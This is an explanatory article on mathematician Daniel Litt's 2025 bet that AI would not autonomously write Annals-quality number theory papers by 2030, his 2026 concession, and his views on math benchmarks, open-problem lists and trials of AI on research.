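# Daniel Litt on AI's mathematical ability and his bet with Tamay Besiroglu

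## The bet, its terms and its early end

Daniel Litt is a mathematician at the University of Toronto who comments publicly on what AI can do in mathematics. In March 2025 he bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 no AI system would be able to write, on its own, research papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in pure mathematics. Litt gave odds of three to one. He conceded in August 2026, more than three years before the deadline and before any AI system had written a paper that met the terms.

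The University of Toronto lists Litt as an assistant professor working in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, and number theory, the study of whole numbers and related number systems. On his website, he describes most of his work as applying arithmetic techniques to classical questions about such shapes. He received his doctorate from Stanford in 2015 and held posts at Columbia, the Institute for Advanced Study and the University of Georgia before Toronto. In the same week as the bet, the Canadian Mathematical Society announced that it was awarding him a national research prize (*Dr. Daniel Litt to receive the 2025 Cathleen Synge Morawetz Prize*, 2025). He had a different reputation on X, where he posts as @littmath. *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, introduces him as someone "generally seen as a skeptic pushing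 back at hype".

Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, in 2022, and was still there when he made the bet. Epoch AI's staff profile *Edu Roldán* lists him as a co-author of an Epoch report dated 21 March 2025. A month later, Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that he planned to leave and lead Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all human work. Litt has since described him as a cofounder of Mechanize. Besiroglu made the bet in his own name, and neither organisation was a party to it.

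### From a thread to a wager

The bet grew out of a joke Litt posted on 9 March 2025, a parody of AI forecasts in which the machines take over everything down to smelling flowers, and then become the flower. According to Be Giant's interview *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, published on 10 August 2026, Litt said in the replies that models would probably be doing high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Besiroglu expected it sooner and proposed a bet.

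Both men therefore expected AI to reach this level eventually, but they disagreed about when. Litt thought it quite likely that AI would be involved in an *Annals*-level paper by 2030, but "quite unlikely that it will be able to produce one on its own". The bet concerned only autonomous work, in which no person supplies mathematical ideas or guidance. An *Annals* paper by a mathematician who used a model to search the literature, or to test a conjecture on examples, would not count against Litt.

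Besiroglu announced the terms on 10 March in a post that the newsletter writer thezvi later reprinted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. He bet that within five years AI would be able to produce *Annals*-quality papers in number theory for at most $100,000 of computing each. He put up $250 against Litt's $750 and called the bet small and mostly symbolic.

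### What would have counted

Besiroglu also opened a public market on the question on Manifold, where people trade on forecasts with play money and the price of a "yes" share serves as a probability. His market page, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), gives the fullest statement of the terms. Litt restated them twice in 2026, and the versions differ.

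| | Besiroglu's market, 2025 | Litt, quoted by Marginal Revolution, February 2026 | Litt in Be Giant, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Number theory | No restriction stated | Number theory |
| Standard | Papers in the *Annals* in 2025 | The best few papers of 2025 | Papers in the *Annals* in 2025 |
| Cost | $100,000 of computing per paper | Comparable to human experts | Not stated |
| Deadline | March 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
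| Judge | Litt | Litt | Litt |

The two cost terms amount to the same thing, because Litt has explained the $100,000 as a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. The other differences matter more. One trader on the market put the journal's output at around 40 papers a year, so "the best few" papers of 2025 would be a higher bar than a typical *Annals* paper. On the other hand, an AI system could win under the February wording with a paper in any branch of mathematics, including those where models were strongest, while a brilliant result in combinatorics would not have been enough under the 2025 text.

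Litt himself had published one *Annals* paper, and a few in journals he considers comparable, by the time he spoke to Epoch AI for a podcast released in January 2026. He said some mathematicians manage about one a year. Under the bet's terms, a paper had to be as good as the journal's 2025 papers, but the journal did not have to accept it. This meant the bettors didn't have to wait for referees, and later changes in the journal's standards wouldn't affect the bet.

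Traders' questions about gaps in the terms soon led to stricter ones. The AI had to do new research, not just produce text that could pass for it. The $100,000 was in nominal dollars, so inflation would shrink the real budget a little each year. When a trader asked whether one paper would settle the bet, Litt answered that he understood the bet to be about a capability, and hence about something repeatable. He made one exception for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture bearing on how the prime numbers are distributed. If an AI proved it autonomously, traders should expect a "yes". On the podcast, he said he wanted to see a system "regularly producing stuff" because it might stumble on one odd counterexample to a major conjecture.

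"Repeatable" still left room for argument. Another question on the market was whether a system could qualify by producing more than one good paper in thousands of attempts, or whether the average cost of a good paper had to stay under the limit. A fellow trader took the second reading, under which a good paper costs *c*/*s* on average if each attempt costs *c* dollars and a fraction *s* of attempts succeeds. At $1,000 an attempt, a system that succeeds once in 50 attempts spends an average of $50,000 per good paper and passes, while one that succeeds once in 500 spends $500,000 and fails. This calculation leaves out the labour of finding the good papers among the failed attempts, and a person who did that work would arguably be giving the kind of help that the terms excluded.

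The arrangement's obvious weakness was that Litt was judging a bet he had money on. The sum was small, but his public reputation as a sceptic was also at stake, and "*Annals* quality" is vague enough that a reluctant loser could call a paper routine or derivative. Still, he was a practical choice, because the papers would be in his own field and few people can judge number theory at that level. To address the conflict of interest, Litt said in advance that he intended to err on the side of giving Besiroglu the win if the situation was unclear.

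Under that rule, vague cases would count against Litt, which reverses the usual advantage of being judge. The fix is only partial, because Litt would also have decided which cases were vague. One trader raised a problem of evidence that the rule couldn't solve. With hundreds of billions of dollars on offer for apparent advances in AI, a company might hide substantial human guidance and claim that its AI produced a result autonomously, which could fool even an honest judge.

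### The odds, and how they moved

Let *p* be the probability that AI succeeds by the deadline. Litt wins $250 with probability 1 − *p* and loses $750 with probability *p*, so his expected gain in dollars is

250(1 − *p*) − 750*p* = 250 − 1000*p*.

This is zero at *p* = 25%. If the true chance is 10%, Litt gains $150 on average, and if it is 50%, he loses $250 on average. Besiroglu's expected gain is the negative of Litt's, 1000*p* − 250.

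The odds Litt offered suggest that he put the chance at 25% or lower, assuming he hoped at least to break even. Besiroglu's median date for the achievement was "maybe just after 2030", which puts *p* a little under one half and his expected gain a little under $250. By his own estimate, then, the bet was worth taking even though he was slightly more likely to lose than to win.

By the time of the podcast, Litt's view had begun to shift. Greg Burnham, the Epoch researcher interviewing him, read the odds as a 25% forecast, and Litt replied that "25% feels a little bit low", though he had no basis for this "besides vibes". Later he said he was still around 25%, perhaps a little higher. Burnham recalled that Besiroglu had moved the other way, towards Litt's position.

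The next change was much larger. In the February 2026 essay that Marginal Revolution quotes, Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." Taken literally, this means he put his probability of losing above 50%, at least double his starting figure, with an expected loss of more than $250. He said he had been updating slowly over the past year and had misjudged existing models, let alone upcoming ones. He thought the error had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content.

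Traders on Manifold had taken that view for months. Besiroglu's market stood at 63% in October 2025 and 56% in December, and was back at 63% in a copy from April 2026. Thezvi remembers an April price of around 50%, which is consistent with a fluctuating price, since traders had placed standing orders at 50%, 53% and 55%. At 63%, Litt's expected loss on the bet was $380. Litt's own estimate therefore changed more than the market price that winter, rising from well below it to somewhere near it.

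Traders disagreed sharply, though the price did not show it. With a little more than four years to go, one trader still put the probability in single digits, arguing that public models made serious mistakes as soon as a question was "not in some sense standard". By this argument, an *Annals* paper needs at least 25 pages of non-standard reasoning without an error, as well as a way to approach a hard problem. The objection was based on the models the trader had used, so it supported a low forecast only if their faults lasted. Litt changed his mind because he concluded that they would not.

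### The concession

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten results on long-standing open problems. Litt conceded within days. Be Giant's article of 10 August places the concession in the previous week, less than 18 months after the bet began. In his concession post, which thezvi reproduces, Litt noted that the bet had not strictly resolved, because he had yet to see an *Annals*-quality paper in number theory. But he wrote that it was "clear I was wrong about what capabilities were necessary to produce one" and that such a paper was only a matter of time.

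Litt could have waited to concede. The terms required repeated results in number theory, judged on actual papers, and by his own account no qualifying paper existed yet. Thezvi thinks the August results went well beyond what the bet demanded, at a much lower cost. That is fair as a comment on their general quality, but it overlooks the restriction to number theory, which Litt still mentioned when he conceded. His concession is best read as a forecast that he was almost certain to lose. It also went further than his promise to give Besiroglu the unclear cases, because the bet was clearly still open under its literal terms.

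Litt told Be Giant that his mistake came from how he had pictured mathematical ability. In early 2025 the models were already superhuman in one respect, since "they knew everything". A person with that much knowledge would be almost guaranteed to do very good mathematics, but the models were not doing it. Litt inferred that they lacked certain capabilities, which would be slow to arrive. He now thinks that some of these were much easier to acquire than he had expected, and that others were unnecessary because the models could make up for them with abilities that far exceed any human's. In his view they still lack many of the skills that a human mathematician relies on.

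The second error was to assume that an *Annals* paper requires everything a human author brings to it. It matters more for anyone trying to forecast AI from a list of its defects. Litt's list may have been accurate in March 2025, and much of it may still be.

The exception he had written into the terms came up soon afterwards. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original one. According to the announcement, the models had also produced 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If Litt had held out in August, he would have faced the question again within four months.

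### Why Litt came to distrust the bet as a measure

Litt and Besiroglu meant the bet as a proxy for a broader question, which Litt described on Manifold as whether the best models have an "absolute advantage" over top mathematicians in research. In economics, a producer has an absolute advantage if it can make something with fewer resources than its rivals. Litt called the market an imperfect proxy and said he was not sure how to rule if models wrote great papers in some parts of number theory and poor ones elsewhere. Later, on the Epoch AI podcast, he called it "a very poor" proxy.

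Litt drew a comparison with human mathematicians, some of whom, he said, are much more capable than he is and can produce an *Annals* paper at far lower cost. If cost per paper measured absolute advantage, they would have that advantage over him, and he would have little to contribute. Yet in some areas he proves theorems that they have not proved, and perhaps could not prove in the same time, because he approaches the subject differently. Maxim Kontsevich, one of the most celebrated living geometers, does not put other mathematicians out of work. A model that can produce papers good enough for the *Annals* might be like one more strong mathematician, very good at certain problems and bad at others.

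To win, Besiroglu needed AI to write excellent papers cheaply in some part of number theory, whereas absolute advantage in research would mean doing better than people in every part of mathematics. Low cost does not imply that advantage either. Burnham asked what would happen if Litt's own brain could run for a hundred subjective years in a minute. Litt expected that he would do a lot of good mathematics and that other mathematicians would remain very valuable, because he feels unsuited to some styles of thinking.

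One of the market's traders had made nearly the same point in 2025, arguing that AI might by 2030 be able to write only a subset of *Annals*-worthy papers. The trader hadn't noticed who had posted the clarification and told Litt that he was "wrong" about his own bet. Estimates posted in the same discussion put the chance of AI being competitive with human mathematicians at more than 70%, and of its being dominant at less than 35%. They imply a chance of more than 35% that AI will be competitive but not dominant, in which case Besiroglu could win the bet even though the answer to the question behind it would be "no".

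Others thought that the gap could not last long. One trader calculated that if an *Annals* paper costs $100,000, $4 million buys a year of the journal's output and $400 million buys a hundred times as much, which the trader valued above all the mathematics that humans produce in a year. That valuation depends on the extra papers ranging as widely as human work does. Four thousand papers from one narrow area of mathematics would be worth much less. The trader who had corrected Litt expected a short gap for a different reason, arguing that a system that reached the *Annals* threshold would probably go on to complete dominance in under two years.

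Litt had once imagined that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. When he gave up the bet, he told Be Giant that this was "definitely not true", since the high-quality work that models were doing covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". He added that it might be true by the following year.

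## What contest and benchmark scores measure

Litt kept his forecast near 25% for most of a year in which AI systems' scores on mathematics tests rose steeply. He accepted the scores as real progress but thought a test designed for people measures something different when a model takes it.

### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest of six problems for secondary-school students. In July 2025 several AI systems reached the gold-medal standard. Litt called this "obviously immensely impressive" in a comment that Willison (2025) reposted, but he said it did not put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "clearly on the horizon". He pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years.

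Litt thought autonomous research faced many of the obstacles that kept AI from doing other jobs. He named long context (keeping track of a large body of material), long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Unclear rewards are a problem for training. Developers can train a model on contest proofs because an examiner can mark them, but nobody can quickly judge how useful a new definition is. Litt added that some or all of these obstacles might soon disappear, or might already have done so. He gave no date for the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's models proved 16 months later.

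Litt later questioned time as a measure of difficulty. On Epoch AI's podcast in January 2026, he said that a professional mathematician would take longer than the best students to solve many IMO problems. Contest problems also draw on a limited set of techniques, while any technique might help in research. His earlier comparison of hours with months therefore shows that research takes sustained work, but it doesn't show how much harder each step is.

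The 2025 contest was also a poor test because a slightly improved system and a greatly improved one could have received the same score. All the gold-medal systems solved the first five problems and got no marks on the sixth, for a score of 83%. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* puts this down to bad luck: five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any a system had solved.

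### FrontierMath and its scores

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard problems with known answers, in November 2024. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位, describes Tier 1 as roughly as hard as difficult undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 as graduate level, and Tier 3 as close to early doctoral research. Epoch added Tier 4 in 2025. Its contributors, mostly professors and postdocs, typically spent weeks on a research project and condensed the result into one question.

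A model can run code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns its final answer, often a whole number. A computer marks only the answer, not the reasoning. Epoch keeps all but twelve problems private, and problem writers are supposed to make their answers hard to guess, though some did this better than others. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, one contributor recalled Litt writing that he had not fully absorbed this requirement when he wrote his problems.

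In the February 2026 essay where he said he expected to lose the bet, Litt put the best FrontierMath scores at about 40% on Tiers 1–3 and 32% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 31%. Scores soon rose much higher.

| System | Version of the benchmark | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (October 2025) | Original | 29% | 10% |
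| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 50% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Corrected | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Corrected | – | 98% |

The figures for Fable 5 are Epoch's, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 98%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems. 量子位 reported that Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

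Scores from before and after June 2026 are not directly comparable. That month Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A correct answer counts as a failure when the answer key is wrong, so the corrections may account for part of the rise.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to much of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the company then had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237, and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, with their solutions. If this access had inflated scores, OpenAI's models should have done worse on the material Epoch kept back. GPT-5.4 Pro scored lower on that material in Tiers 1–3 (42%, against 52% on the rest) but higher in Tier 4 (55% against 25%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 20 Tier 4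 problems held back, the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage.

### How knowledge can replace reasoning

Litt explained his objection to such scores on the Epoch AI podcast. A person working on a hard problem knows only a small part of the literature. Partway through, they find they need a fact they don't have, and it takes a lot of reasoning to work out what that fact could be before they can look it up or prove it. A model that has memorised the literature may already have the fact, so it only has to see that the fact applies and finish the calculation. The same correct answer is then much weaker evidence of reasoning in the model than in the person.

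Someone with no training who is asked whether 2,027 is the sum of two square numbers might start by subtracting squares from it. Subtracting 45² leaves 2 and subtracting 44² leaves 91, neither of which is a square. After more attempts, they might notice that every square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4. They could prove this, since (2*k*)² = 4*k*² and (2*k* + 1)² = 4(*k*² + *k*) + 1. The sum of two squares can therefore leave only 0, 1 or 2, but 2,027 leaves 3, so the answer is no. The hard part was suspecting that remainders mattered, and anyone who has memorised the fact about remainders can answer in seconds.

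This has happened on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes a public sample problem that depends on a formula from a 2020 paper. In some attempts, Google's Deep Think recalled the formula but credited the wrong paper. In others, it tried to derive the formula and succeeded only by calculating small cases and guessing the pattern. Epoch AI also reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

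Marking only the answer can also hide bad reasoning. Epoch AI gave Deep Think a 2024 IMO problem that needs almost no background knowledge, about a snail crossing a board of hidden monsters. The model gave the correct answer, 3, in four of ten attempts, but its argument was wrong every time. It would have scored 40% under FrontierMath's marking, though none of its attempts would have counted as a valid solution at the IMO.

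Some high scores reflect the intended reasoning. According to 量子位, Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier AI attempts had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own. His account answers the worry about guessing for that one problem, but it doesn't show whether Astra worked out the key steps or already knew them.

### The Deep Think ratings

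On the podcast, Burnham cited Epoch's analysis of Deep Think in support of Litt's argument. When Epoch built Tiers 1–3, it asked each problem's author to rate, from 1 to 5, how much background knowledge, precise execution and creativity the problem needed. It later compared these ratings with the problems Deep Think solved. Google commissioned the work, and Epoch kept editorial control.

Epoch AI found that Deep Think's success on a problem had a correlation of −0.22 with the problem's background rating, −0.24 with its precision rating and −0.09 with its creativity rating, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one. The model did somewhat worse on problems that demanded more knowledge or more careful calculation, and the link with creativity was much weaker.

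Burnham told Litt there was "no correlation" with creativity, which overstates the written result. Its p-value was 0.07, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear about 7% of the time if there were no real relationship. That does not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but it does not show that there is no relationship.

The analysis supports Litt's claim that FrontierMath scores depend heavily on knowledge. It fits less well with the idea that models had already memorised the whole literature, because then problems needing more background shouldn't have been harder for them. Litt asked whether Gemini's knowledge of advanced topics might be weaker than other models'. Burnham replied that GPT-5 and others showed the same pattern, which suggests that they had gaps too.

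The correlations cannot show that creativity was unnecessary. The authors had no common standard for rating it, and inconsistent ratings pull a correlation towards zero even when creativity matters. They were also rating difficulty for people. If an author had to invent a step that was already in some obscure paper, the problem might score high for creativity and still be routine for a model trained on that paper. Litt described this effect, but in the data it looks the same as careless rating.

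### Whether shallow generalization is enough

Even if Litt is right that the tests miss an ability, research may not require it. He suggested in the February essay that a model might be able to do research if it could sustain "shallow generalization" for long enough. He uses this term for solving a problem by a small step from known results, without a new idea.

He had been moving towards this view in January. Litt had said on the podcast that models lacked good ideas, but also that they might do good research if they could work for six months. Burnham pointed out that these statements were in tension, and Litt agreed. He described a continuum between applying a known technique and inventing one, and said that a new technique was arguably "taking 100 different things and putting them together in some way". He thought time was one ingredient, but could not tell whether it was the only one.

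Long chains of small steps require high reliability. If an argument has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being correct, and nobody catches the mistakes, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being correct. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. An improvement too small to notice on short problems could therefore determine whether a long proof is correct. If Litt's February suggestion is right, knowledge and precision matter for research after all, and FrontierMath scores were better evidence of progress towards it than he had said.

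### A list of unsolved problems

Setting unsolved problems is another way to test for more than memory. Epoch AI does this in FrontierMath: Open Problems, which began with 14 problems in January 2026 and grew to 50 in July. Litt sits on its editorial board with the mathematicians Thomas Bloom and Dan Romik. The board reviews problems that other mathematicians propose, and each problem goes into one of four notability tiers. The definitions below come from Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, and the examples come from its announcement of the pilot, *FrontierMath*.

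| Tier | What it means | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it | Build a network that improves a bound in Ramsey theory |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher would be happy to produce work like this regularly | Build a family of surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
| Major Advance | A typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | Find a polynomial whose symmetries form the group M23 |
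| Breakthrough | Mathematicians in every area would want to know | Find an algorithm that decides whether changing one crossing unties a knot |

Each problem has a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A computer can quickly check all 222,778 pairs of rows, but finding such a grid is very hard. When a problem requires infinitely many constructions, the verifier can test an algorithm on a set of large cases, which gives strong evidence but not a proof.

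This rule excludes a large part of mathematics. In the board's commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Romik notes that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would fit the format but a proof would not. The list favours combinatorics and number theory and includes little theory-building. Litt said on the podcast that in some areas of algebraic geometry and number theory, his own fields, no question has the required form. First Proof, in which mathematicians give AI systems problems from their own unpublished research, does require proofs, but experts have to read them.

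But a list of problems fixed in advance makes it harder to report only the successes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on how results are usually reported: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Litt recalled an OpenAI paper that had looked at about ten problems from conference proceedings and solved one. A reader who heard only about the solved one would overestimate the model. The list also records how interesting mathematicians found each problem before AI solved it, so nobody can easily call it trivial afterwards.

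Epoch AI has not kept entirely to this principle. The first AI solution to a problem on the list came from GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved a conjecture that the mathematician Will Brian had published with a colleague in 2019 and had tried several times to prove. Brian had rated the problem Moderately Interesting and planned to publish the solution, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed the problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem fell below the minimum standard. That decision may have been right, but the list was meant to prevent such later downgrades.

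Litt's other concern was that an unsolved problem need not be hard. He calls a problem attention-bottlenecked if it is unsolved mainly because few people have spent time on it. He said mathematicians specialise so narrowly that perhaps ten people understand the words in a typical problem. He also said some records on problems like those on the list came from a simple search someone ran on a laptop over a weekend. But he saw evidence that neglect doesn't explain every unsolved problem. If mathematicians regularly overlooked easy solutions, more of the famous conjectures should turn out to have very short proofs, and few do.

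The M23 problem shows how hard it is to tell whether a problem is unsolved because it is difficult or because few people have tried it. Litt thought it was probably hard and that many people had tried it, but that a large, well-funded effort would solve it. A team using AI had solved it by August 2026. Epoch AI first credited the solution to humans, because one author said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and applied it to several.

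Epoch has provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which three people and Anthropic's model Claude found in August. Another problem on the July list amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in papers dated 4 December 2026.

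OpenAI also has a financial link to this benchmark, though a looser one. Epoch owns the benchmark and received a grant from Schmidt Sciences, but it also sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI is the only buyer it has named. Litt said on the podcast that developers could train a model to find constructions like these, since a verifier gives a clear signal of success. He added that the skill might not carry over to proofs.

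The list gives no percentage score for each model, because Epoch retires a problem once someone solves it. To measure a success rate, Epoch built a separate test from 68 significant unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%, on a budget of $300 a problem. Further attempts brought the total to five, at a cost of over $220,000. Astra's 98% on Tier 4 came out the same month, but the Erdős test also requires every proof to be in Lean. The AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is 18 pages long in its human-readable version and 1.2 million lines long in Lean, so a model could find a correct proof and still fail the test.

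## What trials on working mathematics showed him

Litt also tried AI models on mathematics he was already working on, and these trials led him to expect modest help with research. In February 2026 he followed a public experiment in which other mathematicians ran similar trials. The experiment went better than he had predicted and helped persuade him that he would lose the bet.

### Litt's own experiments

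Litt has tested language models on mathematics since GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In February 2025, a month before making the bet, he judged o3-mini-high, an early OpenAI reasoning model, useful for research. Later he spent eight hours trying to get a counterexample from GPT-5 Pro without giving it hints. He discusses these trials in *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, the February 2026 essay in which he wrote that he expected to lose the bet.

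Litt described several more experiments in *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work*, the slides of a 2026 talk at MIT. In December 2025 he gave GPT-5.2 Pro a draft paper in which he had only sketched the proofs of two lemmas (intermediate results), asked it to complete them, and raced it. Litt finished first, but both of the model's proofs were essentially correct, and he preferred its handling of one step to his own and adopted it.

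Over the same winter break he used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write programs that search for a rare kind of geometric structure. The programs found thousands of examples, which helped him form conjectures. He calls the code "extremely low quality", but six months earlier he would barely have considered trying such a search. In another project, he and Josh Lam answered a question that Belkale had posed in the *Annals* in 2022. A computer search produced candidates that met a numerical condition. Litt then asked ChatGPT 5.4 Pro to check a subtler condition instead of writing more code to do it.

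### Lines on a cubic threefold

One experiment in the slides shows in detail which parts of the work the model did. It came out of a question by the mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre. Most of the basic groups of continuous symmetries belong to infinite families, but five exceptional ones, G₂, F₄, E₆, E₇ and E₈, do not. Serre asked whether the exceptional groups occur as the symmetries of motives, abstract objects that number theorists associate with shapes. Mathematicians had since found that they do, but a stronger, geometric version of the question was still open for E₆.

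Krämer, Litt and Maculan settled that case in *E₆-local systems from cubic threefolds* (2026). They started from a cubic threefold, a three-dimensional shape defined by an equation of degree three. The straight lines on it form a surface. If the threefold changes gradually and then returns to its original form, certain data attached to the surface come back rearranged. They showed that, for suitable data, these rearrangements generate E₆ in a precise sense. Litt says they used no AI to prove the main theorem.

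AI came in on a side question about the rank of a map attached to the surface, which is the number of independent directions in the map's output. The authors had shown that the rank was either 50 or 51, the largest possible value. Finding out which took four steps:

1. To show that the rank was at least 50, the authors used a calculation on one especially symmetrical threefold. No model could do it correctly unaided, but recent versions of ChatGPT and Claude could with some hand-holding.
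2. No model could prove that the rank was at most 50. The authors couldn't either, after an hour or two of trying.
3. The authors then worked out examples of the dual map, which runs in the opposite direction. The inputs that it sends to zero, called its kernel, seemed to pick out a known curve on the surface, made up of "lines of the second type".
4. They gave this conjecture to Google's Gemini Deep Think and asked it to prove or disprove it. The model returned an essentially correct proof that combined several obscure facts about cubic threefolds.

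If the kernel picks out a curve, it must be nonzero. The rank is then below 51, so it is 50. Litt thinks existing tools could not have found the geometric explanation in the third step by themselves. Once the authors had a precise statement to prove, Deep Think's knowledge of the literature was enough.

Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on Deep Think, helped strengthen a second lemma. The paper needed neither improvement, and Litt lists both under the heading "LLMs as a luxury good". Many similar attempts failed and produced dozens of pages of incorrect arguments, which he found unpleasant to sort through. He doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown.

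### A percent or two

On Epoch AI's podcast in January 2026, Litt doubted that the tools would raise mathematicians' productivity by more than "a percent or two". He compared them with Google. Older mathematicians had told him that search engines helped, but that the effect was hard to find in the field's output. Models made it quicker to look things up, but a shortage of good ideas was a bigger constraint. If a mathematician spends 4% of the week searching the literature and a model halves that time, output rises by about 2%.

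Litt didn't base his figure on any measurement, and he complained that people who reported large gains weren't running rigorous tests either. His own experiments are consistent with a small gain if productivity means papers finished, because the E₆ paper would have existed anyway. The thousands of examples from the Codex search are harder to reconcile with a small gain, since he probably wouldn't have attempted that work without the tool.

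He also found that AI made bad papers harder to spot. In September and October 2025, 12 or 13 papers with "Hodge conjecture" in the title or abstract appeared in the algebraic geometry section of the preprint server arXiv. The conjecture is one of the most famous open problems in Litt's field. All but one of the papers were nonsense, and perhaps six people had posted several each. He couldn't prove that language models had written them, but he thought it was clear from the style. He would once have spotted such nonsense in ten seconds, but now he needed a few minutes because the introductions read like real mathematics. The count is weak evidence of what models can do for a competent user, because people who post false proofs of a famous conjecture are an unusual group.

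An expert working alone can still tell a correct proof from a plausible one. When Litt calls Deep Think's argument essentially correct, that is good evidence that the model could produce such an argument. The failures he saw are weaker evidence of what models can't do, because a different prompt or a hundred more attempts might have succeeded. He was also testing the models in algebraic geometry, one of their weaker areas. On the podcast he said they were much better at optimization and inequalities, and that in algebraic geometry they mostly looked for a closely related result and added a step or two.

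### First Proof in February 2026

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) covered more fields and let anyone try. Eleven mathematicians chose ten questions from their own research, mostly lemmas from larger projects, each with a proof of about five pages that had never been online. They published the questions and kept the answers encrypted for about a week, until 13 February. In their preliminary tests, the best public models struggled with many of the questions when given a single attempt.

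The organisers counted a solution as autonomous if the AI produced a proof that met the usual standards of the mathematical literature without relying "on human input for any mathematical idea or content". A person also could not help it find the core of the problem. But the organisers set no rules for taking part and did not grade the answers.

Litt forecast that AI would solve two or three of the ten problems, and thought four or five was plausible. During the week he looked over many of the proofs circulating. Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, reports that Litt found most of them bogus. He called it "absolutely very impressive" that models were sometimes right, and added that they were "generating a huge amount of garbage".

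AI systems solved six to eight of the First Proof problems, according to an estimate that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, gave to Johnson (2026) in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*. Most of the evidence comes from two companies. OpenAI judged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that an unreleased model had probably solved problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) reported in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that Aletheia had solved 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Together, the two lists cover eight problems, or six without problem 8, on which experts split five to two, and problem 6, where the doubt concerned human help.

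Even the lowest figure is higher than Litt had thought plausible. But that figure combines the best attempts of different systems, and no single system solved more than six. The successes also came from an unreleased model and a specialised agent, neither of which Litt could have tested by chatting with a public model.

### How autonomous was problem 6?

Problem 6 asks whether every network contains a fairly large set of nodes with only weak connections among themselves. OpenAI's proof led to a dispute about how much the model had found alone. The company said it ran the model "with limited human supervision". Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising earlier, and after hearing from experts they asked for more detail in some proofs. They also passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts.

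Deciding which strategy looks fruitful takes expertise, and OpenAI's staff had it. The researcher James Lee said that problems 4 and 6 came from "fields familiar to many of us". An expert who sends a model back to one approach out of five may well be helping it find the core of the problem, which the definition rules out. But one can argue that the staff supplied no mathematical idea, since the strategies came from the model. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter because OpenAI published examples meant to simulate its staff's exchanges with the model, not the full record.

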